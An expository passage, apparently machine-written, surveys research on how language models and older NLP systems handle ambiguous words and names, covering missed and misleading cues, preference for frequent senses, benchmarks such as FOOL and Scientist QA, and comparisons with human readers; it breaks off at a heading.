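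The US Open error looks like a pure case of missed context. Both candidates are sports events, so the model had the right category but chose the wrong event, even though "Tiger" pointed to golf. In the Fox Sports error, the model chose a programme when the name referred to a channel. But this text also had a cue, in the phrase "an advertisement for a golf tournament on Fox Sports". The word "on" alone is weak evidence, since guests also appear "on" a programme. But a whole tournament is more likely to be on a channel, so a reader could just as well have counted this error as missed context.

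*Improving Entity Linking by Modeling Latent Entity Type Information* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examined the errors that DeepED, a 2017 program for linking names to the entities they refer to, made on a collection of news stories. The study defines a "type error" as one where the program chose an entity of the wrong category although the nearby text held a cue to the right one, so every type error is both a wrong category and a missed cue. More than half of DeepED's errors were type errors.

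Chen and colleagues' example begins "In Milwaukee, Marc Newfield homered". DeepED linked "Milwaukee" to the city's baseball team, the Brewers, although "In" suggests a place. Chen and colleagues could explain the error from how DeepED works. It compares a candidate with up to 100 words around the mention, ignoring their order and leaving out very common words, which normally include "in". The words it weighted most heavily included "inning", "games" and "Brewers", which all fit the team. DeepED also represents entities mainly by topic. For example, the entity it placed closest to Steve Jobs was Apple, which is related to him but is a company, not a person.

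Chen and colleagues then added a component that uses BERT, an early language model from Google, to represent the words right around a mention, with the name itself hidden. This removed 67% of the type errors, so most of the wrong categories were due to a cue that DeepED had no good way to use. Chen and colleagues attribute over 90% of the remaining type errors either to the program giving too much weight to how often a name refers to each entity, or to mistakes in making the entities in a document fit together.

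Whether a category is wrong also depends on how fine the categories are. The two US Opens are both sports events, but a hierarchy as detailed as YAGO's could list one as a golf tournament and the other as a tennis tournament. By that standard, the model that missed "Tiger" also chose the wrong category. A scheme with only the broad categories of person, place and organisation might not separate a TV channel from a TV programme.

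### Sorting by result, then by cause

A cleaner scheme would fix the list of categories in advance and ask, for each error, whether the model chose an entity of the right category and what caused the wrong choice. Anyone with the category list and the gold label can look up the answer to the first question. The second is harder, and a missed cue is only one possible answer. The model may also have given too much weight to a common reading or to a misleading cue, or it may never have learned the right reading.

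| Mention | Chosen reading | Right reading | Right category? | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "US Open" after "Tiger lost" | Tennis tournament | Golf tournament | Yes, both are sports events | Too little weight on "Tiger", or too much on the more common reading |
| "Fox Sports" after "a golf tournament on" | TV programme | TV channel | No | Too little weight on the phrase, or a category question asked too early |
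| "Milwaukee" after "In" | Baseball team | City | No | A program that ignores word order and common words |

Only the Milwaukee row has evidence for its cause. When Chen and colleagues changed the program, most errors of that kind disappeared. The other two causes are guesses from reading the sentences.

Such guesses are often wrong. Wu and colleagues looked at 192 errors in which an older question-answering program gave the wrong name, date or number, but of the right kind. To test the obvious explanation, that the wrong item had distracted the program from the right one, they replaced the wrong item in each passage with a meaningless symbol and ran the program again. The program gave the right answer in 91 cases, so the explanation held up in just under half of them. It gave a different wrong answer in 56 cases and chose the same stretch of text as before, symbol included, in the other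 45.

Wu and colleagues also recommend looking at the items a model gets right. The same program was 79% accurate when the passage contained a possible distraction, compared with 68% overall. Someone who read only the errors would have thought distractions were a much bigger problem than they were. The count from KORE and ACE2004 also leaves out correct answers, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3.5 made good use of a single cue like "Tiger".

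Two similar tests would suit errors with names. One is to point out the cue, for example by adding "Pay attention to who lost" to the prompt for the US Open sentence. If the model then chose golf, it must have had enough information about Tiger Woods but failed to use it. If it still chose tennis, it might not have connected "Tiger" with golf, or the common reading might have outweighed the cue. The test needs a comparison prompt that draws attention to an unhelpful word, because being told to look again may be enough to change a model's answer.

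The prompts in *OneNet* (2024), a method that uses language models to link names to the entities they refer to, come close to this. They advise the model to look for clues to the mention's category and cues that distinguish the candidates. But they give the same advice for every text, and the model must still find the cue itself. A better score with such a prompt would not show whether the model had previously overlooked a particular word.

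The other test is to supply the category, for example by telling the model that Fox Sports is a TV channel. If the model then chooses the right entity, the wrong category caused the error. This test works only where the model had the category wrong. For the US Open, "sports event" would fit both candidates, and "golf tournament" would give away the answer.

Running both tests on the Fox Sports sentence would show whether a missed cue led to the wrong category. If drawing attention to "a golf tournament on" corrected the error, the cause would be a missed cue. If the model chose correctly only when given the category, it might not associate that phrase with a channel, or it might have too little information about Fox Sports. Pons and colleagues ran neither test on the 12 errors in their study.

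Researchers have supplied the category to other systems, some of which predate chatbots. *DeepType*'s developers used this idea to decide which categories their program should learn. For each possible set, they measured how accurate the program would be if it always received the right categories, and compared that with its accuracy without any. They also considered how easy each set would be to learn, because even the best categories wouldn't help if the program couldn't predict them.

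When Chen and colleagues supplied the right categories from a detailed list, F1 on their main test set reached 96.4, compared with 93.5 for their own BERT-based program. When they used categories predicted by another program, F1 was only 91.4, lower than the 92.2 that DeepED achieved without them. Errors in the predicted categories apparently lowered F1 more than the correct ones raised it.

*To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) compared language models' answers to questions such as "Provide the founding year of Apple" with their answers to versions that name the category, as in "company Apple". Even with the category named, the models answered for the right reading 90.5% of the time, so naming the category doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

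Finding the cause of a failure sometimes requires a further question. When asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, replied that Boeing was a corporation and not a person. William Boeing founded the company. The model may have lacked information about him, or it may have had that information and still used the more common meaning of the name. Asking it who founded Boeing would help distinguish between these explanations.

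## Missed cues and the preference for frequent readings

When Mixtral answered that Boeing was a corporation, it gave the reading that is far more common in text. The leading explanation for missed cues is that models favor frequent readings. Some senses of a word appear much more often than others in training text, as do some of the people and things that share a name. A model therefore starts with a strong prior for the frequent reading, and in the odds formula, the weight it gives one weak cue is too small to overcome that prior.

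Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put this account into mathematical form. In their model, a text activates competing associations, each leading to a different answer, and an association that is common in training text starts with more weight. In the simplest version, the text has no effect on how the model weighs two candidates, so the more frequent association wins. This assumes that the model ignores the cue, which is what needs explaining. A fuller version lets the text multiply or divide the weight of each association by a factor of up to B. The frequent reading is then sure to keep the greater weight if

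prior odds of the frequent reading > B²

If B is 5, a cue can shift the odds by a factor of 25 at most. A reading that starts out 100 times as likely as its rival is still at least 4 times as likely with the cue.

If the account is right, models should tend to err by choosing the more frequent reading, and they should err more often when the intended reading is rarer.

### Accuracy on rare senses

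Two test sets of English words are relevant to the effect of rarity. 42D has 370 items from 42 subject areas, with rare and specialised senses. hardEN has 476 items that earlier disambiguation programs all got wrong. Many of these items involve rare senses, but they were not chosen for rarity.

Meconi and colleagues tested language models on both sets and on a larger general set. They also tested ConSeC and BEM, two programs built for word sense disambiguation and trained on sentences with labelled senses. The table gives F1 scores for a prompt without worked examples.

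| System | General test | 42D | hardEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 76.8 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.9 | 74.6 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3 | 59.5 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.3 | 24.3 | 13.9 |
| ConSeC | 83.0 | 56.6 | 7.4 |
| BEM | 79.5 | 53.2 | 0.0 |

Every system did worse on 42D than on the general test, as the frequency account predicts. ConSeC lost 26 points and GPT-4o only 5.5, though they did about equally well on ordinary text. 42D has 370 items, so GPT-4o's score on it has a margin of error of about 4 points, and its drop could be quite small. 42D also covers more specialised subjects, which may lower scores for reasons unrelated to how common a sense is.

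The hardEN scores are harder to interpret. BEM scores zero because the set contains only items that it and the other programs tested got wrong. Such items are also more likely than others to have a wrong gold label. GPT-4o's score of 45.6 therefore doesn't mean that it misses more than half of all rare senses.

Results from Philippov and colleagues limit how strong the preference can be in newer models. In about 1,870 of their test items, the writer meant a sense other than the most common one. GPT-5.5, the best model, got about 214 items wrong across the whole test set. Even if all of its errors were on items with rarer senses, it got at least 88% of those items right. For GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model that scored 82.7%, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 55%. The older model could therefore have a strong preference for common senses, but the newer one could not, at least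 on edited prose with several cues per sentence. The preference could still matter when there is less context.

### Which way the errors run

Lower accuracy on rare senses doesn't show that a model chose the common sense instead. It might have chosen another rare sense or misunderstood an unfamiliar subject. Researchers have to check which senses the model chose in its wrong answers to find out whether it favors common ones.

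Meconi and colleagues examined 70 errors that GPT-4o made on a sample of 400 general test items. They judged 45 to be borderline cases caused by WordNet's fine distinctions and 25 to be serious, meaning an expert would be unlikely to make them. A human expert made 35 errors on the same sample, only 2 of them serious.

Two examples from Meconi and colleagues show that a missed cue needn't come from a preference for the frequent sense. In a sentence about "five men and women" ringing church bells, GPT-4o took "men" to mean human beings in general. The words "and women" made clear that "men" had its ordinary meaning, adult males, so GPT-4o missed a cue that supported the more common meaning. In the other sentence, a stranger "started to cross the street" as a van roared towards him. GPT-4o chose the sense "move or jump suddenly, as if in surprise or alarm" over the much more frequent meaning,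 to begin something, perhaps because the roaring van suggested alarm. Meconi and colleagues chose both sentences to illustrate types of error, so the examples don't show what share of errors favours the frequent sense and what share favours a rarer one.

Changing what a model has learned gives better evidence for the account. In *BALANCER*, Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026) trained three small open models further on sentences with labelled senses, in which common senses have many more examples than rare ones. If frequency in training shapes the preference, this should improve scores on ordinary text and lower them on rare senses, and it did. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 66.1 to 76.2 on the general test, but fell from 47.1 to 23.4 on 42D and from 34.2 to 10.4 on hardEN. The other two models showed the same pattern, losing 8 and 33 points on 42D.

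The fall on hardEN is unsurprising, because the set consists of items that programs with similar training got wrong. The fall on 42D is more informative, and suggests that the models chose common senses, because a general loss of ability would not easily explain the gain on ordinary text. The result also resembles what happened with "may" and "must", where two models leaned towards the common meaning only after training on large amounts of text. It doesn't prove that the models chose common senses, since the training could have damaged their understanding of specialised text in other ways.

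### Common senses at the top of the list

WordNet lists a word's senses from most to least frequent. If a test's prompts keep that order, a model that tends to pick options at the top of the list will seem to prefer common meanings.

Shuffling the list of definitions separates a preference for frequent meanings from a preference for early options. When Meconi and colleagues put the definitions in random order, the average score across 16 models fell from 76.5 to 74.7. Most of the larger models lost little. GPT-4o fell from 82.3 to 81.3 and Gemma 3 27B from 78.8 to 78.3. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest, fell from 56.3 to 40.4 because much of its apparent skill had come from choosing early options. Phi-3.5 mini, another small model, improved by about two points.

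Philippov and colleagues ran a similar control with much newer models and concluded that listing definitions by frequency did not explain the models' high scores. Together, the two experiments rule out list position as a major cause of strong models' answers, but not a frequency preference learned in training. A model that learned to favor the firing of a gun as the meaning of "shot" can still choose that definition when it is moved to fourth place.

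Testing for the learned preference requires changing how familiar the senses are to the model, not where they appear.

### Equal examples for every sense

Sumanathilaka and colleagues tried to do this with BALANCER, a program that gives the model the same number of example sentences for each candidate sense. It works in these steps:

1. A language model removes senses that clearly contradict the sentence and keeps the doubtful ones.
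2. It searches dictionaries, encyclopedias and other websites for two example sentences for each remaining sense.
3. It checks that every sense has two suitable examples. If not, it searches again and rewrites the list, at most twice.
4. The final model, which has no web access, receives the sentence, the senses and the examples. It follows a step-by-step prompt and chooses a sense.

One test sentence was about the group that most "living" fish belong to. WordNet's senses of "living" included "true to life" and one for stone still in its natural place. The first step narrowed these to "still in existence" and "still in active use". The search then found two examples for each, including a sentence about the dodo for the first and one about living languages for the second. With these examples, the final model correctly chose "still in existence".

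The first three steps always used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from Google. The table shows how several final models scored on their own and with BALANCER.

| Final model | 42D alone | 42D with BALANCER | hardEN alone | hardEN with BALANCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.8 | 86.0 | 45.6 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.6 | 83.3 | 39.5 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.5 | 83.6 | 48.1 | 62.5 |
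| Qwen3-4B | 47.1 | 75.8 | 34.2 | 57.5 |

These gains are large and cost about two pence per word. Removing unlikely senses helped the smaller models but added almost nothing for GPT-4o, which scored the same on 42D without that step. GPT-4o's score on 1,205 difficult items in German, Spanish, French and Italian also rose from 54.4 to 62.4 when it saw every sense.

A web search could find the test sentences themselves, but Sumanathilaka and colleagues found no exact matches between them and the examples, and little overlap in wording.

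BALANCER adds information only about the candidate senses and leaves the context of the sentence unchanged. When the program corrects an error, the sentence must therefore have already contained a usable cue that the model had not used properly. This supports the view that many errors on rare senses come from missed cues rather than from sentences too ambiguous to resolve.

Equal numbers of examples may not have caused the gain. Sumanathilaka and colleagues compared several versions on 42D. With examples from a collection that covers common senses better than rare ones, GPT-4o's score fell from 76.8 to 70.3, and it often gave the dominant meaning for words with many senses, as the frequency account predicts. With web examples but no checking, it scored 74.3. Both scores were lower than its score with no examples. The full version, with checking and correction, scored 86.0.

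The unchecked version also searched for equal numbers of examples, but many of the results lacked the target word or used it in the wrong sense. Checking both restored the balance and improved the quality of the examples. Separating the two effects would require a version with checked but unequal examples, such as four for the common sense and one for the rare sense. If that version also scored about 86, good examples would matter more than balance.

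### Outweighed or never learned

Good examples might help by offsetting a preference for the common meaning, or by teaching the model how the rare meaning is used. In the second case, the model missed the cue because it hadn't learned enough about the rare meaning to recognise it, not because a strong prior made it ignore the cue.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *RoDEval* for the second kind of explanation, that models choose wrong definitions because they have not fully learned all the senses of a word. Most tests score each sentence separately, so a model can score well overall even if it has learned only a word's common meaning. Zhang and colleagues scored whole words instead. They moved the right definition to different places in the list of options and gave credit for a word only if the model's accuracy on it stayed high enough in every arrangement.

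The best of five models fully handled 58.2% of the words. It was also wrong in a quarter of the cases where its output indicated that it could identify the meaning. The five included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and none was newer than those two.

The score for whole words is strict, since one error can disqualify a word, and it doesn't identify the cause of the error. A model that has learned a rare sense but underrates its cues fails in the same way as one that has never learned the sense. The two explanations also overlap, because when a sense is rare in training text, the model learns a low prior for it and has few chances to learn which words accompany it.

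A model that doesn't know a sense of a word needs definitions or examples, while one that knows the sense but doesn't apply it might only need to be asked to reason for longer. To tell which problem a model has, one has to test its knowledge of the sense separately from its choice of sense, as a study of scientists did.

### Two scientists and one deciding fact

Hu and colleagues built a test called Scientist QA, in which a model reads a short description and decides which of two scientists it fits. They started with the Wikipedia profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names and had a program find the most similar pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that broadly fitted both people, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. After removing faulty items, they had 2,925 questions.

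One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The candidates are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Both fit the first two facts, but Einstein won the Nobel Prize, so the answer is Witten.

The answer depends entirely on the last fact in the description, so the test isolates whether a model uses a decisive cue. Everything before that fact fits both people, so the context is thin even though the description is several sentences long. The candidates have different names, so this is not a test of ambiguous names.

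In separate conversations, Hu and colleagues asked each model whether Einstein had received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten had. They did the same for the deciding fact in all the other questions. If a model answered both correctly but still chose the wrong scientist, it had apparently failed to use a fact it could recall. In another version of the test, the prompt included both scientists' full profiles, so the model didn't have to recall anything.

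The table gives the results for four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The models had no access to web search.

| Model and reasoning | Wrong choices | Questions with both facts known | Wrong choices when both facts were known | Wrong choices with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 0% |
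| DeepSeek V3.2, none | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.2% | 0% |

With low reasoning effort, Claude chose the wrong scientist in 699 questions. In 424 of these, or 61%, it had answered both factual questions correctly. Across all eight settings, this share ranged from 36% to 80%. It was highest for Gemini, which rarely chose the wrong scientist and answered almost all the factual questions correctly.

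The models could compare two people when they were given their profiles, but had difficulty recalling the deciding fact at the right moment. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal. This fits the explanation, since a model that works through the candidates one by one has more chances to recall what it has learned. However, more reasoning helped GPT-5.2 only a little, and Gemini made slightly more errors with it.

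The models probably knew less than their answers to the factual questions suggest, because they could guess a yes-or-no answer correctly. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort answered exactly one of the two questions correctly in 362 cases. If in all of these it knew one fact and guessed the other wrongly, there should be about 362 more cases where it guessed correctly and so appeared to know both. If it chose the wrong scientist as often in those cases as in the first 362, which was 37% of the time, they would account for 133 of its 159 errors with "known" facts.

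That is close to a worst case, since a model may give the same wrong answer consistently rather than guess. For Gemini with low effort, the same calculation explains only 16 of 57 such errors. Gemini's errors are therefore the strongest sign that a model can have learned a deciding fact and still not use it. Gemini also helped write the questions, which makes its low error rate hard to compare with the other models' rates but doesn't explain why it contradicted facts it had stated correctly.

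All eight settings failed the same ten questions. In one, the models had to choose between the chemists Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold based on an award, and all wrongly chose Arnold. Hu and colleagues see a shared bias in these cases. A mistake in the answer key would produce the same agreement, so each question needs checking before it counts as evidence of bias.

### Athletes, musicians and buildings

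Hu and colleagues then wrote 1,500 similar questions, 500 each about athletes, musicians and buildings, and tested GPT-5.2 on them. It answered 464 of the athlete questions correctly, 452 of the musician questions and 413 of the building questions. Its overall accuracy was 88.6% (1,329 of 1,500), close to its accuracy on scientists.

In each group of 500 questions, GPT-5.2 correctly gave the relevant facts about both candidates for 425 and lacked at least one fact for the other 75. It made 87 errors on buildings, so at least 12 came from questions where it had given both facts correctly. For athletes and musicians, with 36 and 48 errors, missing facts could explain every wrong choice. The extension therefore shows that the task is difficult for other kinds of entity too, but as evidence that models fail to use facts they can state, it adds much less than the questions about scientists.

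### Does the famous candidate win?

If models favor frequent readings, they should tend to choose the more famous candidate when a name is ambiguous. Older programs that link names to entities showed this effect. In 2021, researchers released ShadowLink, a test set of short texts in which a name could refer to a well-known entity or a less common one. All the popular linking programs they tested were considerably less accurate on the less common entities. They called this effect entity overshadowing.

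Scientist QA shows the opposite pattern. Hu and colleagues measured fame by the length of a scientist's Wikipedia page, its number of views and its number of external links. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions. If models simply preferred famous people, they should have made more errors on those questions. All eight settings made fewer:

| Model and reasoning | Wrong choices when the wrong candidate was more famous | Wrong choices otherwise |
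|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, none | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 8.2% | 13.5% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that fame itself doesn't drive the models' choices. They suggest that particular associations mislead the models, such as the link between Einstein and special relativity. A model might still rank Einstein first when the description says the person did *not* formulate special relativity. This is a narrower version of the frequency account, in which the errors depend on how often a person appears together with a certain prize, university or theory. The researchers couldn't test this directly by counting those pairings because they had no access to the models' training text.

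Fame may also have two opposing effects. It makes a person a more likely answer, but it also means that a model has learned more about that person and can more easily rule them out. A model usually has the fact that rules out someone as famous as Einstein, but may not have it for an obscure chemist. In another result that supports this, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort chose wrongly 46% of the time when it lacked the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist, and 32% of the time when it lacked only the fact about the right one. The error rate was higher without the excluding fact in all eight settings.

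The design of the test also leaves less room for overshadowing. The prompt names both candidates, so the model doesn't have to recall the less famous one. "Tiger lost the US Open" doesn't list the two tournaments, so a model has to recall the golf one before it can weigh the evidence for it. The results from Scientist QA are therefore evidence against a simple preference for famous people when the prompt lists the options. They are much weaker evidence about how models read a short message that contains a shared name but doesn't list the people who have it.

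## Misleading cues, and how people weigh a word against its context

A misleading cue is a feature of the text that favours a wrong reading and gets too much weight. The sentence "A six-game begins this Friday in Phoenix" comes from a basketball story, and a word seems to be missing after "six-game". When Pons and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to pick the right "Phoenix" from a list of names, it chose the basketball team over the city. The model used the context, but it gave the basketball topic more weight than the word "in", which calls for a place.

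A misleading cue is the opposite of a missed one, but the two can produce the same answer. Suppose that in basketball stories "Phoenix" means the team four times as often as the city, and that a writer is 50 times as likely to put "in" before the name when the city is meant. (These numbers are invented.) The odds of the city are then 1/4 × 50, or 12.5, which is a probability of 93%. There are at least two ways for a model to get this wrong:

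- It gives "in" a weight of only 2, so the odds of the city are 1/4 × 2 = 1/2.
- It weighs "in" correctly but takes the topic to favour the team by 100 to 1, so the odds are 1/100 × 50 = 1/2.

In both cases, the city's probability falls to 33% and the model chooses the team. It misses a cue in one case and follows a misleading cue in the other.

Saying that the model ignores context is therefore too simple. Prompting it to rely more on context could backfire, because that might increase the weight of the topic as well as the weight of "in". Adding more text doesn't reliably help either. When Meconi and colleagues showed their models the sentences before and after the one containing the target word, most of the models did not improve.

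One way to tell the two errors apart is to take a sentence a model already reads correctly, add a word that suggests the wrong meaning, and see whether the answer changes.

### Crisp apples and innovative apples

Ballout, Dedert and colleagues (2024), in *FOOL ME IF YOU CAN!*, built a test like this, called FOOL. It covers 20 nouns with two unrelated meanings each, such as "apple" (the fruit or the company) and "crane" (the bird or the machine). It has four sets of sentences:

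- **Ordinary:** "An apple is a refreshing snack on a hot summer day."
- **Helpful adjective:** the same sentences with an adjective that suits the meaning, as in "a crisp apple".
- **Clashing adjective:** the same sentences with an adjective that suits the other meaning, as in "an innovative apple".
- **Realistic clash:** new sentences, all written by hand, that use vocabulary from the other meaning in a natural way. One is "Holding an apple, I scrolled through news about rival tech companies."

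The first three sets have 1,810 sentences each, and the realistic set has 1,019.

Ballout and colleagues gave chatbot models such as GPT-4o the sentence and asked them to choose between the two meanings. For BERT and T5, two older families of Google models, they took the vector for the ambiguous word and found the three closest vectors from labelled example sentences, usually 20 to 40 per meaning. They took the majority meaning among those three as the model's answer. The table gives F1 scores, and guessing would score about 50.

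| Model | Ordinary | Helpful adjective | Clashing adjective | Realistic clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 97.0 | 97.8 | 87.4 | 68.9 |
| T5-large | 98.4 | 98.7 | 89.6 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.6 | 99.0 | 79.0 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99.4 | 99.8 | 90.7 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98.1 | 99.0 | 78.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.8 | 99.9 | 90.7 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 99.9 | 86.0 | 95.6 |

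Adding one clashing adjective lowered GPT-4o's score by almost 14 points. The rest of the sentence had been enough for a nearly perfect score without it, so the adjective caused the new errors. This comparison is much better evidence of a misleading cue than a guess based on a single wrong answer.

BERT-large and T5-large both beat GPT-4o on the clashing adjectives, though each has fewer than a billion parameters. Ballout and colleagues think these models are less easily misled by a clashing adjective because they process the words on both sides of the noun together. However, BERT-large's lead is about 25 sentences out of 1,810, and the comparison is uneven because only the older models had labelled examples to draw on. GPT-4o did far better than both on the realistic sentences.

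Mistakes about an "innovative apple" are also hard to interpret, because people rarely write such phrases. A later team left this set out of its tests for that reason, citing a sentence in which a man swims to "the innovative bank". The realistic set is a better guide to ordinary use. On that set, the error rate fell from 27.5% with GPT-3.5 to 4.4% (about 45 sentences) with GPT-4o.

In the realistic set, models generally did worse on words with one dominant meaning, such as "digit". Misleading cues are more effective when the model already favours the wrong reading. Models also had trouble with "gum" and "letter", whose two meanings occur in similar contexts. They did well on "Java", because texts about the island and the programming language share little vocabulary.

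### Later scores, and a debate about a cell

*MADAWSD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on FOOL's realistic set. The best were Qwen-Plus, a commercial model from Alibaba, with an F1 of 86.6, and DeepSeek-V3, with 84.0. Both were newer than GPT-4o but scored well below its 95.6. GPT-3.5 scored 73.8, close to the 72.5 it scored in the earlier study, so the two studies seem roughly comparable. There don't seem to be published FOOL scores for the leading models of 2026, so the existing results are best read as a record of earlier models.

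Zhang and colleagues also wrote a Chinese counterpart with 20 words and 1,000 sentences. One word can mean either a typhoon or a performer's stage presence. In one sentence that uses it, a stage manager shouts that the typhoon is the night's most attention-grabbing guest star. DeepSeek-V3 scored 78.8 on this set and Qwen-Plus scored 77.7.

Asking the models to think step by step lowered all five scores on the English set. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 84.0 to 77.8. In one example, a model correctly identified "Apple" in "Apple has snacks in the kitchen for all employees" as the company when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it chose the fruit, on the grounds that a company would be an unusual thing to find in a kitchen. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a misleading cue can enter the reasoning early and distort every later step.

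Part of the drop may have come from using a second model to extract the final answer from the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 also lost 3.4 points on FOOL's ordinary sentences, where nothing was misleading. On the Chinese set, step-by-step prompting helped four of the five models. The drop therefore doesn't show that reasoning generally makes models easier to mislead, and it is weak evidence about newer models trained to reason.

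Debate worked better than reasoning alone. Zhang and colleagues had two copies of a model argue about the meaning while a third moderated, which raised every model's score on the English set by about four points. One debate concerned a biologist who "kept reading about mitosis and meiosis while lying in his cell". One side argued for the biological meaning in both rounds. The other replied that nobody can lie in a microscopic cell, and the moderator agreed. The model could evidently produce the decisive argument, even though the biology vocabulary also drew it towards the wrong meaning.

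Some of the remaining answers counted as errors may not be mistakes. In one sentence, a man receives an envelope and carefully reads "every letter on it". Zhang and colleagues concede that people would struggle to choose between the two meanings of "letter" there.

### How readers settle on a meaning

Psychologists have studied ambiguous words for decades, mostly by measuring how long people take to read or recognise them. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Context and POS in Action*, describe three main theories. In the first, all of a word's meanings briefly become active and context then selects among them. In the second, context activates only the meaning that fits. In the third, meanings become available in an order that depends on how common each is and how strongly the context supports it.

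The idea of a changing order comes from eye-tracking research by Duffy, Morris and Rayner (1988). Readers looked longer at a word with one dominant meaning when the preceding text supported its rarer meaning. On this account, the context makes the rare meaning available sooner, but the common meaning comes to mind anyway, and the reader needs extra time to choose between them.

People therefore also have priors about what a word means, and these still affect them when the context is clear, partly by slowing them down. Most tests of language models record only the final answer, so they can't show whether a model that answered correctly nearly chose the common meaning.

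People also recognise an ambiguous word more slowly when its meanings are both nouns, as with "match", than when one is a noun and the other a verb, as with "bark". Xie and colleagues caution that such experiments often show words in isolation, where people may respond to a familiar spelling without fully processing the meaning.

### Hiding the word or its context

Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, tested how much people and BERT rely on a word and how much on its surroundings, which reading times don't show. They trained and tested BERT on complete texts, on texts with the target word masked, and on the target word alone. For four of the datasets, they also gave people the same kinds of input.

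One of the four was *AM2iCo* (2021). Each item marks a word in an English passage and a word in a passage in another language, here Chinese, and the task is to decide whether the two words mean the same thing. About a quarter of the items are designed to catch models that rely on context alone. They keep the passages of a matching pair but mark a related word instead, such as "NASA" in place of "Apollo", so both passages are still about spaceflight but the marked words no longer match.

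| | Context only | Word only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69% | 68.5% | 87.9% |
| BERT | 66% | 61% | 71% |

With only part of the input, BERT was not far behind people. With both parts, people improved by 19 points over their better partial score and BERT by only 5. Liu and colleagues express reliance on context as a ratio:

context bias = (score with context only − score with no text) / (score with both − score with no text)

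If the score with no text is 50%, people gained 37.9 points from the full input and 19 points without the word itself, a ratio of 0.50. BERT gained 21 points from the full input and 16 without the word, a ratio of 0.76.

On another test, BERT did slightly better than people when the word was hidden, scoring 65% against their 61%. One item asked whether "breed" had the same meaning in "a new breed of entrepreneurs" and "the breed of tulip", and the right answer was no. With the word hidden, a person guessed that it was "type" and reasonably answered yes. BERT answered no, but it also answered no when the researchers put "type" in both sentences. They substituted the person's guess in 11 items where it changed the right answer, and BERT kept its old answer in 7.

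The closest parallel to the "Phoenix" error comes from medical and biological names. A version of BERT had to link the name "Miltoniopsis" to a database entry, in a sentence that said botanists once assigned many more species to *Miltonia*, including *Miltoniopsis*. It chose the entry for *Miltonia*, but it chose correctly when given the name without the sentence. On both medical collections, the models did at least as well with the names alone as with the full text, because few of the names were ambiguous and the context mostly added distractions.

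The human results come from small samples, with two people per condition judging 100 items each, but a gap of 19 points is too large for sample size to explain. However, BERT is a small model from 2018, and the researchers had trained it on each task. It may have learned shortcuts from those datasets that a chatbot answering a question would not use.

### One adjective apart

Xie and colleagues compared people with somewhat newer models on 64 Chinese homonyms. They wrote eight pairs of sentences for each word, 512 in all, and asked how similar the word's meaning was in the two sentences, on a scale from 1 to 7. In half of the pairs, the sentences were nearly identical. In one such pair, artists complain about "unpalatable" *fensi* (vermicelli) in one sentence and "out-of-control" *fensi* (fans) in the other. A single adjective determines the meaning, so these pairs are a good test of whether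 a reader uses a single cue.

The 55 participants, all native speakers at university, were right 86.9% of the time. The best model, Qwen3-8B-Base, reached 68.9%, and only a few of the models did better than chance. The human figure leaves out five people who scored below 70%, but including them would have lowered the average only to about 84%, even if they had guessed every answer.

The gap probably exaggerates the difference in understanding. The models named in the results had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and some gave the same rating to all 512 pairs when the researchers took each model's most likely answer. Xie and colleagues worked around this by comparing the total probability a model gave to the ratings on each side of the scale. A model that can't use a seven-point scale may still distinguish noodles from fans, and a larger model might have done much better.

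Similar sentences misled both people and language models when the word's meaning differed between them. People took longer to judge such pairs, though they usually overcame the misleading context, and Qwen3-8B-Base gave the right answers a lower probability. When the meanings were the same, similar sentences helped both. Pairs that were harder for a smaller Qwen model also tended to take people longer.

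Xie and colleagues suggest that people did better because they used parts of speech and the models did not. The evidence for this is thin. When similar sentences used a word in different senses, people were slower if one sense was a noun and the other a verb. This shows that grammar affected their speed, but not that it helped them answer correctly. Grammar also affected the larger Qwen model, in pairs where the word had the same meaning.

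### Cues "a human would use"

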